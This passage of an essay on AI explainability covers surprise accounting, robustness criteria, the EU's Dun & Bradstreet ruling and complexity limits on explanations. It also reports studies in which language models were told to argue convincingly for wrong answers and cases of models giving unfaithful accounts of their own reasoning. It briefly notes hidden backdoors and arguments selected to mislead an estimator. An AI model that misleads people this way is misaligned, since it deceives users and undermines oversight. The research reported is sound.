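Because of this pattern, the two halves tend to disagree. Their signals start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If we know nothing about the AND and OR gates, the expected correlation halves at each of three layers, to −0.125 at the final gate. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both halves are FALSE. This would happen with probability 0.25 if the halves were independent, but the negative correlation lowers that by 0.25 × 0.125, to 0.21875. The circuit should therefore output TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise is about 91.17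 bits, and the total is 107.17.

The AND and OR gates also form a pattern. Wherever the upper half has an AND, the lower half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven matches add 7 bits, for a total of 23. "Not (*p* and *q*)" means the same as "not *p*, or not *q*", so swapping ANDs with ORs and negating the inputs makes the lower half's output the opposite of the upper half's. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains.

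| What one has noticed | Cost of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. Alone, it hardly seems worth noticing, but the complete explanation depends on it. Someone who kept only ideas that immediately saved many bits might never have found that explanation.

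The two quantities correspond to the length of a compact proof and the strength of its guarantee. ARC's version has the advantage of measuring both in the same unit, so one can add them and rank any two explanations. It also covers explanations that are not proofs. For example, "The final gate is an OR" doesn't prove anything about the circuit's output, but it removes more than half the surprise.

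ARC believes that proofs are too strict for large networks because they have to allow for every possible interaction between parts. It prefers to assume that parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection, and then to revise the estimate. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved it. ARC applied the approach to the network that picks the largest of four numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. Unlike a valid proof, though, an estimate can be badly wrong if the network contains a connection that nobody has found, such as a hidden backdoor.

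Surprise accounting also depends on which possibilities one treats as equally likely in advance. The lending model's table has eight results, each either a loan or a refusal, so they have a surprise of 8 bits. The rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment, or who has both a low income and a short address history" removes all of that surprise. But it is one of 256 possible rules, and if all are equally likely, specifying it also takes 8 bits, so it is no better than listing the table. The rule does better than the table only if one assigns simpler rules a higher probability from the start, so the accounting can't itself justify preferring them.

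### When explanations agree

Researchers who can't compare an explanation with the truth can still check whether it stays consistent when they repeat the analysis or switch methods. Schuster and Boge propose two criteria of this kind and regard both as necessary for a trustworthy explanation.

*Explanation method robustness* requires a single method to be consistent with itself. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and *X*(*z*) is the method's explanation of a case, then:

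- if the distance between *z*₁ and *z*₂ is below some limit, the distance between *X*(*z*₁) and *X*(*z*₂) must be small
- if the distance between *z*₁ and *z*₂ is above some limit, the distance between *X*(*z*₁) and *X*(*z*₂) must be large

The limits depend on the context. The second condition rules out an explanation that never changes, but Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to it, since two very different applicants may have been refused for the same reason.

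*Explanatory robustness* requires different methods to agree about the same case, and not to agree when the cases differ. The methods must have the same goal, and their results may first need converting into a common form, for instance by turning a list of Shapley values into a heatmap. Schuster and Boge want researchers to check each method separately before comparing them.

Popular methods have failed both criteria. In one study, adding a constant to the input left a network's predictions unchanged but altered several kinds of saliency map, which highlight the important parts of an image. In another case, two completely different predictions for an image had nearly identical saliency maps. Some studies have found that LIME rarely agrees with SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

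Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Methods that share an assumption are not independent. For example, comprehensiveness and the attribution with the lowest infidelity for single removals both rank the loan applicant's missed payment last, although it was enough by itself for a refusal. They agree because both start from the full application and remove one fact.

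Disagreement between measures can also mislead, since sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict without either being wrong. Schuster and Boge could answer that their criterion doesn't cover these measures because they have different goals.

Schuster and Boge acknowledge that their argument is conceptual. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria is a reason to distrust an explanation, but nobody has yet shown how often explanations that pass are correct. Schuster and Boge suggest testing this on models whose correct explanation researchers already know. The shuffle networks are not ideal for this, because Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of theirs.

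## What makes an explanation understandable, and can people tell a true one from a false one?

An explanation can be true of the model, better than the alternatives and backed by a proof, yet not help the person who asked for it understand the output. The loan applicant could receive the lending model's exact formula and still not know whether to reapply. The applicant also needs an explanation they can understand, which requires more than familiar words.

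### Knowing a reason and being able to use it

Someone can know a reason without understanding it, even when every word is familiar, as in "the model refused you because of your missed payment." Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the Earth is warming but doesn't understand it, because they can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped.

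*Axe the X in XAI*, a later chapter by Páez, treats understanding as the ability to use what one knows. An applicant who understood the refusal could predict what the model would do with other applications, say what would have happened if the facts had been different, and decide what to change or dispute. "Because of your missed payment" is a poor guide to all of this. It wrongly suggests that a friend with a low income and a short address history, but no missed payment, would get a loan, and that the applicant need only clear the missed payment to get one.

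An advantage of this view is that researchers can test people's understanding instead of asking them whether they feel they understand. The results for popular kinds of explanation are discouraging. In an experiment cited by Páez, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked participants which factor had decided a piece of advice from a system, and what the system would advise in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals did no better on either task than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules got better at naming the decisive factor but not at predicting new advice. In another experiment, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people very little in predicting what a network would do with new images.

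Páez argues that a counterfactual shows people how to change an output but not why the change would work. Suppose the lender writes, "You would have got the loan with no missed payment and a higher income." This is true, but the applicant can't infer from it that a longer address history would have worked as well as the higher income. Páez prefers small stand-in models, such as a short decision tree, whose branches a reader can follow to other results. For the lending model, the rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment, or who has both a low income and a short address history" lets a reader do this. Few real models can be captured in one sentence, so their stand-ins will be wrong about some cases.

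Acting on an explanation also takes knowledge of the world. Páez criticises many counterfactual methods for varying each input as if the others would stay the same. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job in another town raises their income but also starts a new address history.

### Why this and not that

Computer scientists have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argued that they should instead look at how people explain things to one another, and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

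The survey found that people prefer explanations that contrast what happened with an alternative, a finding Mittelstadt and colleagues drew on. Miller calls this alternative the *foil*. For this applicant, the foil is getting the loan. No single change would reverse the refusal, but removing both the missed payment and either of the other facts would.

A notice that gave only one reason would hide this. If it named the missed payment, the applicant might spend months getting the record corrected and be turned down again with a score of 0.8. An applicant told only about their income could find better-paid work and still score 0.6. Each notice would name a fact that helped raise the score, but an applicant who changed only that fact would still be turned down.

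The foil can also be another person. Suppose the applicant asks why they were refused a loan when their neighbour, who also has a low income, got one. The answer is the applicant's missed payment and short address history, either of which would have led the lender to refuse the neighbour too. The low income they share can't explain the difference.

Páez points out that contrastive explanations and counterfactuals are different, though XAI researchers often call a counterfactual a "contrastive explanation". "Why a refusal rather than a loan?" asks for facts, while "What would have got me a loan?" asks about a hypothetical situation, so answering one may not answer the other.

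Miller also found that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, influenced by their biases. This is a reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't justify a notice that gives only one reason, because the lender can state both grounds in a sentence: "Your missed payment was enough for a refusal, and so were your low income and short address history together." When a model has hundreds of inputs, any selection short enough to read will probably leave out something that mattered.

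According to Miller, statistics are less satisfying than causes unless they come with a causal explanation of the statistics themselves. An applicant told that the model refuses three of the four combinations that include a low income will still want to know why it refused their application.

Finally, Miller describes explanation as social. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and chooses what to say based on what they think the other already believes. An adviser who learns that the applicant already knows about the missed payment can skip it and talk about the combination of income and address, while the writer of a printed notice has to guess what the applicant knows. The applicant can also ask the adviser, "What if I wait a year?"

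These findings describe what people look for in explanations and what satisfies them. They come mostly from research on explanations of everyday events, not of learned models, and they don't show whether a satisfying explanation is true. A lender could satisfy an applicant with a false explanation by inventing a single reason the loan was denied rather than approved and putting it in words suited to the applicant.

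### Good for an audience and a purpose

Some philosophers, including van Fraassen, define an explanation partly by its audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question regardless of who hears it, from pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. The paper favours pragmatic theories for AI because the demand for explanations comes largely from people who legitimately expect to understand the systems they deal with.

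Páez questions whether an account of a model has to be strictly true. Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true, and Páez thinks this is impossible for an opaque model's individual decisions. He therefore argues that XAI should aim at understanding, which is possible even when an account is partly false. A subway map, for example, is easier to use because it distorts the distances between stations. Páez uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such simplified models, which are adequate for some purposes and not for others.

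An obvious objection to dropping the truth requirement is that pleasing falsehoods could then count as good explanations. Chemists once explained fire by saying that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Without a truth requirement, it is hard to say why this explanation fails. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whom Páez quotes, imagines someone who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. This person doesn't understand why the house burned down, however well the story suits them. A lender could likewise tell every rejected applicant, "You were very close, so try again next year," and many would find this clear, kind and even motivating, whether or not it was true.

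Páez requires a stand-in model to be comprehensible to its users, but also as faithful to the original as possible and completely open about its limitations, so pleasing an audience isn't enough. The subway map meets this standard because it correctly shows the lines, stations and interchanges that passengers rely on. Which inaccuracies are harmless depends on the purpose, but accuracy is still required.

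Testing people with what-if questions will expose many pleasing but false explanations, though not all of them. If an applicant was told they were "very close", people may predict approval next year, but the applicant will be refused again if nothing has changed. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1, however, correctly predicts the answer to every sum Claude gets right, even though the evidence indicates that Claude added 36 and 59 in another way. That explanation is good enough for a pupil checking the sum but would mislead an engineer trying to repair the model.

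Páez's premise also seems too strong, since a limited statement about a model can be strictly true, like the guarantees that Ignatiev's method proves.

### What the EU's highest court requires

European law requires an explanation to be both true and intelligible. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

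The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A court in Vienna asked an expert what this meant in practice. The expert thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought Dun & Bradstreet should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

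In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Merely handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

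The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. So the explanation must let them understand which of their personal data were used to make it. Having a complicated system doesn't exempt a company from this duty.

"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires it to be comprehensible. A company can meet one requirement and fail the other. The formula for the lending model's scores is faithful, but an applicant who received only the formula would have to do some algebra to find out what had gone wrong.

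The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for a company to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, but it did not make this method compulsory. The method can mislead people like the loan applicant. If the lender changed one fact at a time, it would truthfully report that none of the changes would have reversed the refusal, and the applicant might conclude that nothing could have helped. To give a useful answer, the lender has to change facts in combination.

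Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, but the ruling doesn't require this. Someone who receives a clear explanation may therefore have little except its wording to judge it by.

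### How often researchers ask the readers

Most papers that propose a way of explaining models don't test whether it helps people. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, only one in five tested its method with users. In a review by Keane and colleagues (2021), which Páez cites, 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations (31%) included a user study.

Nauta and colleagues report reasonable criticisms of user studies, including that they are expensive, hard to replicate, and biased towards simple explanations that match what people already expected. This bias is a good objection to asking people whether an explanation is faithful. It is a weaker objection to asking them to predict a model's next output, because their predictions can be checked against what the model actually outputs.

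### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Whether people can tell a true explanation from a false one matters more now that language models can produce a fluent argument for almost anything. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues took 500 common-sense questions and chose a "second-best" answer to each, which the question's makers had marked as wrong but which was only slightly worse than the right one. They told language models to argue that this answer was definitely correct. Three people rated how convincing each answer was, before and after reading the argument, by giving it a 1, 3 or 5.

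GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases were much smaller for Claude (from 3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (from 3.74 to 3.84). These are old models, and the study's design has weaknesses. Before anyone had read an argument, the average rating differed by almost 0.8 between the groups of raters, which is larger than any of these increases. Some of the answers counted as wrong were also defensible, such as "trouble" for a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

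Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, from two collections and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. They then collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each rater saw an answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. They compared these ratings with those from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments.

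An argument in favour of an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 in one collection and 0.45 in the other, but lowered that of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, readers start to doubt that it is obvious. Together, these changes shrank the gap between right and wrong answers from 1.76 points to 1.03 in one collection and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the other. People still rated the right answers higher on average, but the arguments made them worse at telling right from wrong on questions they could have answered unaided.

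In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in honest explanations.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as evidence that people find language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers are wrong. This goes somewhat beyond the findings, because Ajwani's and Palta's teams instructed models to defend answers that the researchers had picked. Their results show how persuasive a model can be on request, but not how often it misleads people when it explains its own answer.

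### Explanations that helped people catch mistakes

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used answers that the language model DeepSeek R1 gave to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

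The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it wrote on the way to the answer), or a summary of that trace. The table below shows the share of wrong answers accepted, calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
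| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |

People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they read arguments both for and against the answer. They were worst when they read only an argument for it, accepting more wrong answers than people who read nothing.

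In a study by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5, so it carried some information. Their conclusion is stronger than these figures support. They say that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was lowest when people saw arguments for and against, at 41 per cent, and highest when they saw no explanation, at 47 per cent.

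All these differences are small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the group that saw both sides got only six or seven more right than the group that saw nothing. Even the best groups were right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Seeing both sides did not help in Palta and colleagues' experiment, where it narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers to 0.97 and 1.46 points. The most likely reason their results differ from Palod's is that their participants already had common sense to go on, and the arguments distracted them from it. Palod's participants had little knowledge of their own, so a list of objections gave them somewhere to start looking. If that is right, a lender's customers would gain more than its credit officers from reading the case against a decision.

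*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. But this doesn't show that the volunteers could spot bad explanations, because people who accept all of a model's output will also do well if the model is usually right. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of the answers wrong.

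Other kinds of information may be more useful than a better argument. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. Readers can check a source outside the explanation, and when they see an inconsistency, they know that at least one of the statements is false.

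Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson to accept an explanation whose reasoning a doctor can see is flawed. They want researchers to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They also suggest that a language model should sometimes present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

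People who can spot a wrong answer may still miss a false account of how the model reached it. A right answer can come with a false account, as Claude's sum did, and the exam experiment would not reveal that. Sharma and colleagues, in a study cited by Palod and colleagues, found that people who saw explanations one at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than responses with genuine ones. CK had a clue that these readers lacked, because the good score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her contradicted the refusal.

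## Can an explanation be sound if no human can follow it?

Dun & Bradstreet told CK too little about how it had assessed her credit. A company could also do the opposite and hand over a complete record of the calculations its model performed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" of an output, and note that every neural network has one. The record would not help anyone understand the output, even though it is true, gives causes (each number in it helps to produce later ones), and amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output.

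### Why a complete record fails

For the version of the lending model that calculates its score from a formula, the record of the applicant's refusal fits on one line:

0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9

Someone who knows which number belongs to which fact can learn a good deal from this, but the record for a language model would be far too long to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. Reading the parameters once would take about 14 years, and the record of a calculation that uses them would be longer still.

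Memorising the complete record would not solve the problem. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a machine that processes information: what it calculates and why, what method it uses, and how its parts physically carry out that method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the complete record at the lowest level. Someone who had memorised it could say what every multiplication produced, but would have to redo the whole calculation to find out what the model would have done with a higher income.

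### Trading error against size

One can write the trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility as a quantity to minimise:

error + λ × size

λ is how much extra error we will accept to make the explanation one unit smaller. For the lending model, the error is the number of table rows a rule gets wrong, and the size is the number of facts the rule mentions.

| Rule offered as an explanation | Error | Size | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
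| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everyone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse anyone with a missed payment | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Refuse anyone with a missed payment, or with both a low income and a short address history | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |

Each rule has the lowest total for one of the three values of λ. Nothing in the model determines which value is right. An auditor looking for unlawful refusals would want a low value, and someone who needs only a rough idea of the lender's policy could accept a higher one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's similar point that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

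Some methods build the trade-off between size and faithfulness into training. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes networks that learn to pick out the part of each input that is enough for their answer. The whole input is always a perfectly faithful explanation, while the smallest explanation, the empty set, is generally unfaithful. On images of handwritten digits, a larger penalty on size produced smaller but less faithful explanations. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) instead fix the permitted error in advance and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it.

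Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on some input. Rao treats the model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures the complexity of each by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the two functions agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model's function, and would be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible.

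The relevant length is that of the shortest description of the function, not the size of the network that computes it. A network with a million parameters that had learned to add perfectly would compute a function that can be written in one line, so the theorem would allow a perfect one-line explanation of its answers. No general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem cannot show how far a particular network can be simplified.

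Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only need to hold near one input. This weakens another of Rao's conclusions, that some proposed regulations are impossible to satisfy because no rules can guarantee unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error together. American lenders' notices and the right that CK relied on concern one decision about one person and don't require a simple replica of the whole model.

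In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends explainable AI for prioritizing readability over completeness and even realism. Giving up completeness is much easier to defend, because a partial explanation can still be true. An explanation that describes steps the model never took is false, even if it is easy to read.

### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

A telephone directory is too long to memorise, but every entry is easy to understand. A network might instead be hard to follow because it relies on a concept that no human has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if it matters to what the network does and nobody could translate it into human terms, whatever help they had.

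Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand what such networks have learned, given the right explanation. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the system's behaviour, and in the weak form, most of it. They may need plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, and may have to learn new concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form of the principle is true. They give no arguments for its truth and invite others to prove or refute it. They also restrict the principle to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for later work to define. Until that class is defined, it is hard to say what would refute the principle.

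They offer an analogy from David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps minds that can explain things are universal in a similar way. But simulating a machine is not the same as understanding it. A patient person with enough paper could simulate a neural network by carrying out every multiplication, and would end up with a complete record that helps nobody understand the network. The analogy therefore works only if minds are universal in a sense that goes beyond following steps.

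Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. Such an explanation could still be too long for anyone to read. For a model with seven billion parameters, an explanation whose length grew with the square root of that number might have about 84,000 symbols, the length of a long essay. If its length grew with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.9, it might have more than 700 million.

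Experiments in teaching people and machines each other's concepts give the conjecture limited support. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for concepts that people and models need to share. They taught a language model one new word for the length of its answers and another for the variety among them, and could then use the words to control both. People already have the concepts of length and variety, so the experiment showed that a new word can steer a model but did not show that a person can learn a new concept from such a word.

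In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, for concepts that went beyond those in human games, and taught them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would choose, and then tried new positions. All four improved. Four players is a small sample, and a player may learn to find a move without being able to state the idea behind it. Still, some of the best players in the world could at least partly learn concepts that came from inside a network.

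### Explanations that only a machine can read

ARC, which proposed surprise accounting, thinks a formal *heuristic argument* can explain a network's behaviour even if people haven't learned the network's concepts. The argument doesn't have to be understandable to humans, although a person might be able to check any one step.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares such arguments to proofs. A program that checks proofs takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A *heuristic estimator* would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and use those arguments to make a best guess at the quantity. It would not have to come up with any arguments itself.

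Their example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the twenty numbers from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, the estimator should treat every digit from 0 to 9 as equally likely. The average is 4.5, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has a proof for every number, it reaches the exact sum, 78.

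For a neural network, the quantity might be how often the network makes a certain mistake, and the list might contain millions of facts about how its parts affect one another. The estimator could use the whole list, even though nobody could read it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi challenge the idea that an explanation only needs to convince someone. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one person convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether there was a swap. If you are right twenty times in a row, your friend has excellent reason to believe you, because the chance of doing that by guessing is only about one in a million. But your friend has learned nothing about what the colours are. Ayonrinde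 and Jaburi conclude that good explanations are "compressions, not cryptography".

This objection applies only partly to heuristic arguments. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which is designed to hide why a claim is true, a heuristic argument would contain facts about how the network produces its behaviour, though it would be too long for anyone to read.

A more serious difficulty is that the estimate can mislead even when every step is correct. If the estimator received only the proof for 104, whose sixth digit is 9, its estimate would rise from 90 to 94.5, further from the true sum of 78. Someone who chose which proofs to submit could shift the estimate a long way without including a false statement. If no human can follow the argument, people can't detect the one-sided selection by reading it.

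Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that cannot predict its own errors. If it can predict that more arguments would raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher. They found this standard hard to turn into a precise requirement that an algorithm can meet. They showed that one natural kind of accurate estimator is #P-hard to compute for the fairly simple problem of estimating the average product of several related random quantities. No fast method is known for #P-hard problems, and few experts expect one. Approximate versions of the estimator are feasible under certain assumptions.

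A general heuristic estimator was therefore still hypothetical in 2024, and ARC's programme still had far to go at the start of 2026. That January, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters without fully understanding it. If researchers cannot yet explain networks of this size by any means, it is too early to ask whether a person could read the explanation of a large model.

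### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang argue that for large models in complicated surroundings, no explanation can be both complete and readable. They prove an inequality and conclude from it that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the environment is complex, so that the right outputs are hard to describe even when one knows the inputs
- the model performs well
- the explanation is completely faithful
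- the explanation is interpretable to humans.

They define each condition mathematically. A model performs well if it assigns a high probability, *Q*, to the right output. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability the model assigns to every possible output. For interpretability, they require only that the explanation be short. A short explanation may still be unreadable, but they rely only on the fact that extremely long ones always are. They measure the environment's complexity by *C*, the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output.

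Measured in bits, the inequality is roughly:

log₂(1/*Q*) + length of the explanation ≥ *C*

The full version also has a small logarithmic term and a constant that is the same for every model. The proof works by building a program that prints the right output:

1. The program contains the explanation, so it can calculate the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outputs.
2. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, and makes each segment as long as that output is probable.
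3. It contains a short number that falls in the right output's segment. Longer segments need fewer digits to locate, so this number takes about log₂(1/*Q*) bits.
4. It finds the segment and prints the output.

The program consists of the explanation, the number and some fixed instructions. By definition, no program that prints this output can be shorter than *C*, so the combined length of the explanation and the number must be at least about *C*.

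Complexity that comes purely from chance does not make an explanation long. Suppose the right output is the result of 1,000 fair coin tosses. A typical result takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but the best possible model gives each result a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so log₂(1/*Q*) is also 1,000. The explanation can be as short as "every result is equally likely". Now suppose the right output is always the same patternless string of 1,000 binary digits. A model that reliably produces it has a *Q* close to 1, so a complete explanation needs about 1,000 bits, enough to contain the string.

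Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate how complex a chatbot's environment is. They hypothesize that no short program could do a chatbot's job. Their evidence is that computers wrote poor text before large language models. The hypothesis is plausible, because a good chatbot has to know a vast number of facts that don't follow from one another.

### What the theorem does not rule out

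The inequality is weaker than the conclusion Suzuki and Wang draw from it. A program can always print an output by containing it, so *C* can't be much greater than the length of the output. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of an answer to be much longer than the answer. For a model that only grants or refuses loans, *C* is a few bits at most, and the theorem places no meaningful limit on how short an explanation can be. If a person can read a chatbot's 500-word answer, the theorem doesn't imply that a complete explanation of it must be too long for that person.

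The constant weakens the result further, because it depends on the program that interprets the explanation. The more knowledge is built into that program, the less the explanation has to contain. Human readers already know a great deal, and a program containing that much knowledge might be so long that the inequality would require almost nothing of the explanation.

The argument is much stronger for a single explanation of everything a chatbot does. If we apply it to the answers to a million prompts at once, the explanation counts only once while the independent facts in the answers add up, so a complete explanation has to contain all or nearly all of them. This supports Suzuki and Wang's view that nobody will ever have a short and complete account of a large language model, but it doesn't show that a complete account of a single answer is impossible.

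Suzuki and Wang describe two kinds of explanation that remain possible. One covers only the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for a given purpose. The other is a complete explanation of a simpler stand-in model, which will usually perform worse. If a lender made its decisions with the stand-in, applicants could get a full explanation of them, but more of the decisions would be mistaken. They leave open how faithful an incomplete explanation of the original model can be.

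They also write that governments and companies should expect explanations of AI to remain unfaithful, but "incomplete" would be a better word. The theorem concerns what Kulesza and colleagues call "the whole truth" (completeness), not "nothing but the truth" (soundness). A regulator can still ask for true statements, in plain language, about the reasons for a decision without contradicting the theorem.

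A short, readable explanation can rest on a long proof. Anyone can understand the claim "The missed payment was enough for a refusal," but if the lender used a neural network, proving it by Ignatiev's method could take a computer millions of steps that no one would ever read. The applicant would still have an explanation they understood, and would rely on the checking program only to confirm that it was true. If ARC's arguments worked, they could similarly support a readable statement about how often a network fails. In both cases, the part that answers the applicant's or the engineer's question still has to be readable, because an unreadable argument could establish something about a model without answering a question from a person who cannot follow any of it.

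### Proofs that a machine has checked

Some mathematical proofs are correct but hard to follow. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied because checking the cases gave them little idea of why four colours should be enough.

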